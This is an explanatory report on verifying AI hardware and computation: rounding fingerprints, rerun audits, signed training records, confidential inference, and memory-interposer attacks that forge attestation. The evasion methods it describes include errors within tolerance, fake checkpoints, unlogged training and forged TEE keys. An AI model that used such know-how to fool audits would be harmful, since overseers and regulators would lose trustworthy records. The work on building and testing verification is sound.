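A company that rents a TPU or a Trainium chip seems to have no way to get a signed report of the chip's firmware, but it can examine the chip's output. Some researchers think the output is better evidence than a signed report. A chip's arithmetic leaves small traces in a model's outputs, and anyone with the same model can look for them without relying on a key that the chip maker installed.

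*FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for checking the answers of commercial AI services, objects that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware. It is just as critical of signed receipts from the provider, because a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

Repeating a computation on a second machine with the right weights can also reveal problems that attestation misses, such as a defective accelerator or weights that someone has changed in memory.

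### Why chips round differently

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The machine is working correctly in both sums. In the first, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100.4 again, which also rounds to 100. In the second, the two small numbers are added first to make 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

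An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which means adding up long lists of products. NVIDIA's GPUs do this in circuits called tensor cores, whose wiring fixes the order in which they add each small group of products. NVIDIA doesn't publish all the details, so Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked them out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. To add sixteen products to a running total, Ampere GPUs, such as the A100, add eight and then the other eight. The later Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, add all sixteen at once and keep 25 bits of precision, compared with Ampere's 24. In one calculation whose exact answer was 0.002, an A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S, from another generation, returned 0.

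Software sets the order of the additions above this level. A library splits each large multiplication into pieces in a way that depends on its version, the size of the matrices and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). The result is a rounding fingerprint, a pattern of tiny numerical differences in the outputs that identifies the chip type and software that produced them.

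The differences are usually too small for a user to notice. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) gives the example of a sum of 10,000 products that should equal exactly 1. An A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. But a language model does billions of such operations, and small differences can change its answer when two answers are almost equally likely. Asked whether England had lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, a small model gave "yes" a probability of 38% on an A100 and 56% on an H100 with different software, which changed its answer from the correct "no" to "yes".

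### Identifying the hardware from the outputs

Schlögl and colleagues used these differences in 2021 to tell four types of ordinary processor apart. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) extended the idea to GPUs and language models. The work was meant to help customers who pay for a model on an H100 but may be getting a cheaper chip.

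The researchers' main method for language models is to ask the model for random words and record the scores it gives to the 256 most likely tokens at each step. Asking for random words is useful because it makes many tokens about equally likely. The researchers split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the bit patterns that each system produces.

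In the hardest test, the classifier had to choose between 18 systems. These combined three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats (bfloat16 and FP16) and three ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The classifier was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on the bfloat16 systems, but its accuracy on the FP16 systems was between 64% and 74%, probably because bfloat16 keeps fewer digits and so rounds more coarsely. In easier tests, its accuracy reached 100%. When it only had to tell whether a cloud server was using an L40 or an A40, it was right about 98.5% of the time.

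The method also distinguished between chips from different manufacturers (an AMD MI300X, an NVIDIA H100 and Amazon's Inferentia) with 96.4% accuracy. But each chip ran its maker's own software, so the classifier may have recognised the software as much as the chip.

All of these results come from "white-box" tests, where the tester knows the model and can run it on each candidate system beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also report "black-box" results up to three times better than guessing, but these are weaker evidence than they sound. In the black-box test on language models, the classifier had to recognise the number format, not the GPU, for a model it hadn't seen before. Its accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing.

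Many chatbots don't reveal their token scores, so Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of the answers. They built 30 systems from three GPUs (the H100, A100 and L4), four programs for serving models and six ways of computing attention. Then they gave each system thousands of prompts on which small numerical differences might change the reply. Some prompts were yes-or-no questions, and others were instructions to find a rare string of characters in a passage or to repeat a sentence 100 times.

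At a temperature of zero, when a model always picks its most likely token, the method identified every component of every system, and 113 well-chosen prompts could be enough. The classifier had already seen answers from each of these systems, so this tested whether it could recognize systems it already knew.

Most chatbots use a higher temperature, which makes their answers vary at random. When testers knew the temperature, the average accuracy for the GPU fell to 78% at a temperature of 0.3 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing. When they had trained the classifier at the wrong temperature, it was barely useful, with accuracy between 34% and 42%.

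A customer could use this method to catch a provider of an open model who advertises H100s but uses L4s. The customer would need examples from both chips, and Wimbauer and colleagues say the method may not work on services like those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because outsiders can't copy their private systems. A dishonest provider could also hide the pattern by adding a little noise to the scores, without much effect on ordinary conversation. Identification can also put an honest provider at risk, since an attacker who learns which serving program a company uses can look up its security holes.

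### Rerunning the computation with a tolerance

An auditor who has the model can rerun a request to check whether the provider's answer is what the model should have produced. But machines that run the model correctly can still give different answers to the same request. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model was asked the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and gave 80 different answers.

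Their solution is to measure the size of the disagreement. To choose a token, the usual software adds a random number to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature, and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the auditor uses the provider's seed, the random numbers are the same, and any disagreement must come from rounding, a mistake or cheating. The auditor calculates

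gap = (highest total) − (total of the provider's token)

If the auditor's totals are 14.20 for "Paris" and 14.19 for "France", and the provider's answer has "France", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider's answer has "banana", with a total of 6, the gap is 8.2, which is too large to be rounding. The gap is zero when the provider's token is the one with the auditor's highest total, as it was for over 98% of tokens in the experiments. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a limit. To set the limit, the auditor runs the correct model on each approved type of GPU and measures how much the honest results vary.

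This takes less computing time than generating the answer again, because the auditor can process all of the answer's tokens at once. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits to save money. It needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect a less drastic change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits.

Allowing more kinds of hardware makes the check less sensitive. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues set the limit from honest runs on both A100s and H200s. The standard version of the check then failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that occasionally picked one of the two most likely tokens at random. It detected both problems when the auditor and the provider used the same GPU and software. So an auditor who knows the provider's hardware can check its answers much more strictly,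 which is one reason to want reliable hardware records even when checking the computation instead of the device.

Other checks examine the model's internal values instead of its output. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact record of these values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It reported detecting every change of model, prompt or number format, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found it less effective against small changes. They also point out that a provider could pass any check of this kind with text the model didn't generate, by running that text through the correct model and submitting the resulting internal values.

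*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the model, based on measurements from four types of GPU. If a challenger disputes a result, the two sides compare intermediate values to narrow the dispute to a single operation, which a small committee can check. The researchers prefer tolerances to exact matching because they think exact matching would force providers to give up fast software libraries and mixed hardware. When they attacked their own system with small deliberate errors, no attack succeeded against the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% succeeded against looser, purely theoretical limits.

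### Cheating within the tolerance

Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. In *The Blind Spots of Detection* (November 2026), Shi, Huang and colleagues tested how much harm someone could do while staying within the normal variation between GPUs. The model they tested was split between several computers with different owners, one of whom was dishonest. Random errors within this range had almost no effect on the model's answers, but deliberately chosen errors within the same range made it fail nearly all of its tasks.

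The researchers tested four checks, including TOPLOC, TAO and a version of DiFR that compares internal values, on three models. In ten of the twelve combinations, the check never identified the computer responsible. Sometimes it accepted the altered run. In other cases it detected a problem but either attributed it to an honest computer further along, where the error had grown, or could not trace its source.

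The failure to assign blame matters less when a single company runs the whole model, because only that company could be responsible. The DiFR version rejected about 99% or more of the altered runs, which would be enough in that case. TOPLOC would still have been a poor defence, since it accepted every altered run of one model and about half of those of another. The attacker in the study did not know which check was in use, and a provider who did might evade it more often.

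These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect record that Yao and colleagues reported. In the new study, TAO's test accepted about half of the altered runs of one model. The difference may be partly because Yao and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, while Shi and colleagues mostly used 16-bit arithmetic, which produces larger rounding errors and so requires a wider tolerance. The new study also applied the test only where one computer passed its results to the next, not at every operation. Shi and colleagues suggest checking each computer's work from the inputs it actually received. This would protect honest computers from blame, but it would not detect cheating that stays within the tolerance.

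### Reproducing every bit

Requiring identical results removes that room for cheating. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is practical because most of the apparent randomness in a model's arithmetic comes from machines adding numbers in different orders. An auditor who knows the order can repeat it. Cankaya has in mind international agreements on AI, where the owner of the computers might cheat if the chance of being caught were low.

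Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two popular programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on rented NVIDIA GPUs, usually with prompts of about 10,000 tokens. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as they used the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs, and batch size. The number of other requests in the batch could change the results, but their contents never did. An auditor can therefore check one customer's answer without seeing other customers' data.

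The one source of real randomness was software that lets different parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which changes from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain routines for models whose weights are stored as integers. The same compressed model gave repeatable results with one routine and different results each time with another. An operator can usually choose a repeatable routine, but an auditor shouldn't assume that every system has one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a study of cryptographic checks, reports 20 repeated GPU runs with fixed settings and inputs, four of which produced different text from the first run.

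The auditor doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya built an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and rounds every result as the GPU and its software would. It reproduces the order in which the tensor cores add, the point at which they cut off extra digits, and the way each software library divides up the work. GPUs also use fast approximations for functions such as exponentials, so the emulator looks up their results in tables, one of them 4 gigabytes, that record what the hardware returns for every possible input.

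The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 36 similar blocks, each containing an attention part and a second part that mostly multiplies matrices. For the second part, the emulator matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 exactly in the main tests. For an attention part on the A100, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. It also reproduced the complete model on the A100 for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. The main failure was on the H100 with inputs of 100 tokens, where NVIDIA's library switched to a secret routine. In one step, 37.9% of the emulator's values were wrong, mostly in the last digit or two. With 250 tokens or more, the H100 results matched, including when the GPU was in confidential-computing mode.

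Badash and colleagues provide separate support for the hardest part of this. Their program reproduced 100,000 random matrix multiplications on ordinary processors without error, and it needed only the type of GPU to do so. They did not test it on a complete model.

For an audit of this kind, the operator would have to record:

- the chip type;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the work was divided between GPUs;
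- the versions of the software, including any custom routines;
- the batch size at each step.

Most of this stays the same for weeks. The batch size changes constantly but is only one number per step. The auditor also needs the input and the sampling settings. The operator needs to keep only a hash of one set of intermediate values from near the end of the calculation, not the billions of values themselves. Almost any earlier change would alter that hash, so the auditor recomputes it and compares it with the record.

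### How many records to check

Recomputing everything would need about as much hardware as the operator has. The auditor can check a random sample instead. As with missing accelerators, the chance of finding at least one false record depends on the fraction p that are false and the number k that the auditor checks:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false and 3,200 are checked at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 exchanges of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would keep about three large server processors busy for a day. Emulation would probably raise that to at least 30 processors. This is a tiny amount of computing compared with running an AI service.

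The formula assumes that the auditor picks each record independently, but the 3,200 exchanges in this estimate come from 50 batches of 64. If the operator uses a different model for 0.1% of its batches, and so falsifies every record in them, checking 50 batches gives only a 5% chance of catching the operator (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). An auditor can avoid this by taking each exchange from a different batch. The operator must also hand over the hashes before learning which records the auditor will choose, because otherwise it could prepare correct records for those alone.

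Sampling works well against a provider that cuts corners on thousands of answers, but poorly against rare, targeted changes. If someone alters one answer in a million, perhaps one about an invasion of Taiwan, a check of 3,200 answers has a 0.3% chance of including it.

### What a match can't show

A rounding fingerprint can't identify an individual accelerator. Cankaya found that different cards of the same type gave identical results, as expected from chips with the same design. The check therefore can't show who owned a card, whether someone smuggled it or how long it has been in use.

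Sometimes the fingerprint doesn't even identify the exact chip type. In Cankaya's test, two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 all produced the same results because they share arithmetic circuits. The H200 has more memory, and customers may pay more for it. Zhang and colleagues could not tell apart two older GPUs, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti, or some versions of NVIDIA's software.

Minor firmware differences weren't detectable in the outputs either. An H100 with a known security hole in its firmware normally calculates the same way as a patched one, so checking outputs can't replace a signed firmware report. Checking outputs also wouldn't reveal a hidden circuit that stays inactive during the test, which is a reason to cut open a sample of chips in a laboratory.

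Unlike a signature, a rounding fingerprint doesn't depend on a secret, so anyone with a good emulator could run a model on another machine and produce the results an H100 would have given. This would be easy for a few answers but very slow for a whole service, because the operator would have to do it for every record in case that record was sampled. The fingerprint is therefore decent evidence about a service that handles millions of requests, but weak evidence about a single answer.

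The operator could also leave a job out of the log. A matching record confirms the declared work, but the same machines may have run other work at another time. Cankaya hopes to catch operators who add undeclared requests to a batch, since a larger batch often changes the rounding. But when the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stopped affecting the results, so this check would miss an extra request there.

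The emulator covers only the use of a finished model. Training requires additional calculations, some of which add numbers in random order. Repeatable versions exist, and Cankaya notes that developers of leading models already prefer them, but nobody in these studies has reproduced a training run bit for bit. To tie particular machines to a training run, an auditor would also need signed records of the work. The emulator also works only for NVIDIA GPUs, so it can't yet check Claude's answers from TPUs or Trainium. Other researchers have analysed the arithmetic of some AMD accelerators.

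Some engineers would rather remove rounding differences than record them. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that produces the same output bits on different processors and GPUs. An auditor could then check an answer on almost any machine without an emulator. But the answer would no longer show which hardware produced it, so a provider could use undeclared chips without changing the output. A regulator who wants to identify the hardware may have to ask operators to keep using software that rounds differently on different chips.

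### Who can do the checking

An auditor needs the model's weights to rerun a request, and the weights of open models are available to download. Karvonen and colleagues tested several companies that offer Llama 3.1 8B by sending requests at a temperature of zero and comparing the replies with those from their own copy of the model. Any customer with a suitable GPU could do the same.

Customers of a closed model can't run the check themselves. *FlashProve-Next* notes that they have neither the weights nor the random seed and don't see everything the provider adds to their prompt. A company such as Anthropic could let an outside auditor run the check, but customers would then have to trust the auditor, and the company would have to trust the auditor with its weights.

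Cryptographic proofs could avoid this. The provider produces a proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the customer can check it without seeing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* did this for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. The customer's check took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the provider's work took about 13.9 hours for one run of the model, even though it proved only five of the calculation's 163 parts, chosen at random. The proof was for a version of the model converted to integers, which can give slightly different answers from the version customers normally use. It also covered only the mathematics, so a customer would still not know which chip had done the work.

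## Can the evidence be tied to a particular training run or answer?

A signed report from an H100 identifies the chip and its firmware at that time. A developer's claim that a model came from a certain training run covers thousands of chips over several months. A customer may only want to know which weights produced one answer, and on which machine. The report is not enough for either purpose, because the same approved firmware will run any model. Engineers know in principle how to link such reports to a training run or an answer, and several groups have built parts of what is needed.

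### From a device report to a signed result

The connection depends on a session key, which is a signing key that software creates for one job. With a confidential virtual machine, the steps could be:

1. An auditor sends the machine a nonce, n. Software inside the protected area creates a session key and keeps the private half there.
2. The software asks the host processor for an attestation report and supplies the value H(k || n), where k is the public half of the session key. The processor signs this value together with its measurements, so the report ties the key to the software that holds it.
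3. The software collects reports from the GPUs and signs them with the session key, to record which accelerators are in the job.
4. Before training starts, the software hashes the code, the settings, the data and the initial weights, and signs the hashes.
5. During training, it regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights so far. For each one, it signs a record containing the hash of the new checkpoint, the hash of the previous one and the hash of the data used in between.
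6. The last record contains the hash of the final weights. The operator sends every record to an append-only log, and outsiders keep copies so that they would notice if anyone removed or changed an entry.

An auditor who receives a model file hashes it, finds the record with that hash, and follows the checkpoints back to the initial weights, checking the signature on each record and the attestation report for the session key. If the developer had replaced a checkpoint with one from another run, the replacement's hash would not match the one in the log.

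The software can get any hash signed with the session key. The auditor must therefore have read the program whose measurement appears in the report, and that program must compute the hashes itself instead of accepting them from the developer.

Even correct hashes can mislead an auditor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a developer who submits "training" code that overwrites the weights with numbers prepared earlier and hidden in the training data. Every signature would be valid, although no training took place. To catch this, the auditor would have to study the code or rerun a random sample of the intervals between checkpoints.

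The record for a single answer is shorter. The server signs the hashes of the prompt, the weights, the settings and the output with a session key that the customer has already checked. Sokolov, who tied an agent's result to a report from an emulated TPM, points out that this works even when a model's output is sampled at random, because the signature covers the text that was produced. But nobody else can regenerate that text unless the record also includes the state of the random number generator.

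Model owners can also link attestation to a particular model by encrypting its weights and having a key server release the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. In a server configuration that NVIDIA has published, the operator must register the hash of the virtual machine's disk image before the key server will release production keys. The owner then knows which software can decrypt the weights. This is weaker evidence for a customer, because an approved server might hold two models and use the cheaper one.

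### Systems that sign training records

The American company EQTY Lab sells a system called Verifiable Compute that roughly follows the steps above. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that hardware keys in the processor and the GPU sign a session key and a record of the software the machine first loaded. The session key then signs any code or data the machine loads for training. According to Intel, the system uses confidential virtual machines on its Xeon processors, connected to H100 or H200 GPUs. Hedera says its public ledger timestamps EQTY's attestations. A timestamp stops a company from creating a record years later and passing it off as old, but it doesn't show that the record is true.

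Petrie and Aarne identify two limits. To use the signatures, an auditor needs detailed logs of all the software and data, and many developers would not want to hand over those logs. EQTY's system makes a record harder to falsify, but it does not stop anyone from training a second model with ordinary software that keeps no records.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on the training platform instead of hardware attestation to certify how a model was trained. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and some settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials with its own key. Developers can't log in or run their own code, because they could then falsify the record. They can only use pre-approved workflows, which currently handle classification and regression with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and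 can't train a chatbot.

For small training jobs on one consumer GPU, producing a record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the job lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a processor core can hash one gigabyte a second, it would need 13.5 minutes for each copy. A cluster with 2,048 servers could split the file and finish in under a second, plus the time to combine the results. So hashing should not be a serious obstacle, even though a full checkpoint also contains other data from training and can be several times larger.

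AIBoMGen's main weakness is that everyone has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service, and that hardware attestation could later let developers run more of their own code. They also describe AICert, from the French company Mithril Security, which uses a TPM's boot measurements to tie a training configuration and dataset to the resulting weights. Like AIBoMGen, AICert restricts developers, who can only fine-tune models inside a ready-made software container.

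Baker and colleagues want records that rival states could trust. In their proposal, secure boot would force every AI chip to run system software that writes a "workload certificate" for each job. The developer would declare whether the job was training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data would be. The system software would compare the declaration with what the chips were doing. During training, for example, accelerators repeatedly combine their updates to the weights, which creates a recognisable pattern of traffic.

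The comparison is necessary because a cheater could disguise a forbidden model as harmless output. Nobody knows how to do it reliably, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem. A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software, but it doesn't force anyone to record every job. AIBoMGen avoids the problem by allowing only a few known programs, and EQTY's system leaves it to the auditor.

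### Twenty-one million reports

A Merkle tree makes it easier to store and check reports from a cluster as large as the one Meta used for Llama 3, which had 16,384 accelerators. The operator hashes each report, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 16,384 hashes into 8,192. Repeating this leaves a single hash, called the root, after 14 rounds, because 16,384 = 2¹⁴. The operator puts the root in the public log.

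To prove that one accelerator's report was in the batch, the operator gives the auditor the report and 14 hashes, one for each round. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. The hashes are 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes in total, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other 16,383 reports.

If every accelerator reported once an hour for 54 days, the total would be

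16,384 × 24 × 54 = 21,233,664 reports

The run would produce 1,296 hourly roots. A second tree could combine these into one root for the whole run, adding 11 hashes to each proof. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, all the reports together would take up about 212 gigabytes, roughly a quarter of the space needed for the weights of the largest Llama 3 model.

Hourly reports would change current practice, since NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The tree also proves only that a report is present, so an operator could leave an accelerator out. The auditor therefore needs a separate list of the machines in the run, and that list keeps changing.

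Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected stops during training, or about one every three hours. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about four a day. Meta also stopped the run 47 times on purpose, for work such as firmware upgrades and changes to settings. Meta doesn't say how many accelerators it replaced, and some probably worked again after a restart. Still, a list of the hardware made on the first morning could easily have been wrong by the evening.

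The operator can keep the record continuous across these interruptions by treating each restart as a new session, with new reports and a new session key. The first entry in the new session has to contain the hash of the last checkpoint from the old one. The auditor would then have to connect several hundred sessions, and would also need new reference values after a firmware upgrade.

### Work that nobody logged

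A complete chain for one model doesn't rule out the possibility that the same machines secretly trained a second. One remedy Baker and colleagues suggest is for each chip to keep a count of its certificates that can only go up, so that an auditor would notice a missing one. Another is for chips to run below full capacity unless someone regularly confirms receipt of their certificates.

Another option is to add up the computing time. Over 54 days, 16,384 accelerators provide about 21.2 million accelerator-hours, and the certificates should account for nearly all of them. Breakdowns make this check less precise. Meta reported that more than 90% of the time went to effective training, which leaves up to 2.1 million hours for everything else. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, took 1.46 million H100-hours, so an operator who exaggerated its breakdowns might have enough spare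 time to train a small model, although a state-of-the-art one would need far more.

An operator could also add a few accelerators that keep no records to a cluster of ones that do, and pass work to the ones without records. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip require a certificate from the others before exchanging data, and encrypt the connection so that nobody can substitute another chip later. All the chips in the cluster would have to support the same protocol, whoever made them.

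It is too late to create such records for models that already exist. A developer can hash the weights today and prove from now on that it is serving the same file, but the hash cannot prove how the weights were made. If the developer kept the old checkpoints and data, an auditor could rerun parts of the training, or test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data it should have seen most recently. Researchers have done only limited tests of these methods. A new model that starts from undocumented weights has the same problem, because its record begins with a hash of weights whose origin is unknown.

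### Confidential inference

Customers who want evidence about a single answer have had more options since 2025. Confidential inference runs a finished model in a protected area so that the provider can't read the prompts. A white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic divides confidential inference into two aspects, protecting the customer's data and protecting the model's weights. The customer's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the attested machine can read it. A sensible answer therefore gives the customer good reason to think that this machine was involved.

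*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services in September 2026. It found that none of them offered attested inference through its standard programming interface or issued certificates linking each answer to its input, weights and hardware. Anthropic and Google do sign parts of their models' reasoning, but only so that their own systems can recognise them when a customer sends them back.

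OpenAI has since started to change this. On 25 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted on attested hardware, and that OpenAI has given no date for general release. Ansari had estimated that attested inference was two to three years from wide deployment, and that certificates for each answer were five to ten years away. The first estimate may be too long.

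The table shows what providers had documented by late 2026.

| Provider | What it documents | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private Inference | Alpha test, small group of businesses |
| Anthropic | A design for confidential inference | No attested service for developers in Ansari's review |
| Google | Private AI Compute | Google's own AI features |
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own AI features |
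| Meta | Private Processing | AI features in WhatsApp |
| Cohere | Confidential computing in Model Vault | Businesses, announced September 2026 |
| Phala and NEAR AI | Attested servers | Developers |

These services differ in how much a customer can check. In Anthropic's published design, a key server decides which machines to trust. Anthropic says it is exploring versions in which other organisations would validate the code and run their own key servers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that Anthropic also announced a scheme in September that keeps customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. That gives customers control of stored data but does not show which machine or weights produced an answer.

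*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design, says the assurances of Google's service are difficult to verify. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that outside auditors can examine it, according to Kerner (2026) in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Publication matters because a customer who can't read the software learns little from its hash except whether the software has changed.

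Phala, a smaller company, offers the nearest thing to a certificate for each answer. Its *Private Inference* provides a signed receipt for a response, an attestation report for the gateway that handled the request, and a reference to the attested session that served it. Customers can also rent hardware, such as Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs, and load an open model themselves. They then know which weights went in, but they can't do this with a closed model such as Claude.

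### After the attestation

In November 2026, attackers broke into two services that specialise in confidential inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes both incidents, in which security failed in different ways.

NEAR AI serves models with SGLang, an open-source program. A flaw in SGLang's function for updating a model's weights while the server is running allows anyone who can reach the function to run their own code. An administrator's password should have protected it, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy through another bug and ran malicious code, even though the attestation had correctly identified the software.

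This is the most serious gap for evidence about answers. Anyone who controls the program that hashes the weights and signs the receipts can change the weights and still sign the old hash. More frequent attestation might not help, because the startup measurements stay the same. Volunteers reviewing NEAR AI's software had noticed the missing password in August, but they did not find the two steps the attacker used.

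The breached server at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks the attack would have failed if Phala had used its protected hardware properly. A few months earlier, *Is private inference real yet?* had failed a group of Phala's models because their startup script let the operator log in remotely. The script was part of the measured software, so the attestation was accurate, but customers would have learned about the remote login only by reading the script.

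Some providers run more than one kind of hardware. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on chips from three makers. A provider might have attestation on only some of its servers, and a valid report from one of them proves nothing about the machine that answers the customer's next request. Encrypting each prompt so that only one attested machine can read it solves this, as long as nobody in between can interfere. Miller describes a flaw at Venice, a reseller of private inference, that could have let someone inside the company substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed it.

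### The cost in speed

Signatures and hashes add little overhead, but running the work inside a protected area can slow it down. NVIDIA says that on Blackwell GPUs, the larger slowdown in inference often comes from sending work to the GPU securely, which affects small pieces of work most. Slower transfers between the host and the GPU can add to it. In a 2024 benchmark of a single H100, Phala measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries and almost none for the largest models.

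Confidential mode can slow training much more when it runs on several accelerators, because they constantly exchange data. In early 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California trained models on four GPUs in confidential mode. Each training step took eight times as long on average as without it, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. The GPUs had to encrypt and check every exchange, and larger models needed more exchanges.

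That result is a poor guide to newer hardware. NVIDIA advertises nearly the same throughput on Blackwell with protection as without it, but no developer appears to have published a measurement for training on thousands of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that companies would accept an extra cost of 1–2% ordinarily, 5% to satisfy a regulation and perhaps 20% with strong support from their leaders. By those estimates, a slowdown like the one on four GPUs would be unacceptable, while 7% might be acceptable under a legal requirement.

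An operator could avoid most of this overhead by keeping records without confidential computing, but those records would only help trace faulty chips, not catch a dishonest operator.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing demonstration would need at least a thousand accelerators and several weeks, so that some accelerators fail and the firmware needs updating. The developer would publish the log during the run. An outside team would secretly break the rules by replacing a checkpoint, adding an accelerator that keeps no records, and training a small model on the side. Auditors not told about these changes would have to find them from the records. The developer would also run part of the training without protection to measure how much the protection slows it.

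The auditors would then take an answer from the finished model and trace it back through the server's receipt, the weights and the checkpoints to the accelerators that did the training. To make this harder, the outside team could have the service use different weights for one request in a thousand. No system described here has been shown to do all of this at such a scale. EQTY's system and AIBoMGen produce records of training, while the private inference services mostly start with finished weights.

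If the auditors missed only the small model trained on the side, a hospital could still use the records to check where its own model came from, but they wouldn't be enough to verify compliance with a treaty that limits what each country may train.

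## Does attestation hold when the machine's owner is the adversary?

The records that tie a model to its training run depend on signing keys inside the machines. A hospital that rents a GPU from a cloud company can usually assume that attackers won't get into the data center. A regulator checking a developer's records can't assume this, because the developer may own the data center and be able to open any server in it.

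Chip makers designed server attestation mainly to protect customers like the hospital from remote attackers, other customers and cloud staff who control the host's software. Since 2025, several teams have tested what happens when the person who controls the software also has brief physical access to the hardware.

### Attacks on the host's memory

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines. A GPU customer relies on this encryption because that memory holds the NVIDIA driver, the verifier and the session keys. But the memory chips are on modules that plug into the motherboard, so someone with physical access to the machine can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the processor.

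An earlier study put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that hobbyists could carry out the attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area.) The team built a device to record the encrypted traffic to DDR5, the current type of server memory, and used the recordings to work out the key an Intel processor uses to sign its attestation reports. The processor had every security update, and Intel's checks gave it the highest trust rating. With the key, the team could sign a report describing any software they liked, on any computer.

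They then tried this on dstack, Phala's software for running ordinary applications under TDX. A chatbot interface passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's checks while its work ran with no protection. The team took a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without stealing a key from a GPU. A genuine processor report makes this harder, because it shows that approved software asked for the GPU's report. If the processor's report is forged, the GPU's report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere.

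AMD's processors were vulnerable too. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips. These chips have a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from a device on the memory connection.

Two attacks on DDR4, the older type of memory, had come out a few weeks earlier. WireTap, by the same group, took less than 45 minutes to extract a key from SGX, an Intel system that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM interfered with memory instead of only observing it, using a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the researchers captured the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one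 was starting. AMD's security processor then attested that the malicious machine was genuine.

Keysight correctly noted on 22 October 2025 that these two attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX, but TEE.fail came out six days later. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also expected a more advanced device to work on DDR5, since nobody had fixed the underlying problem.

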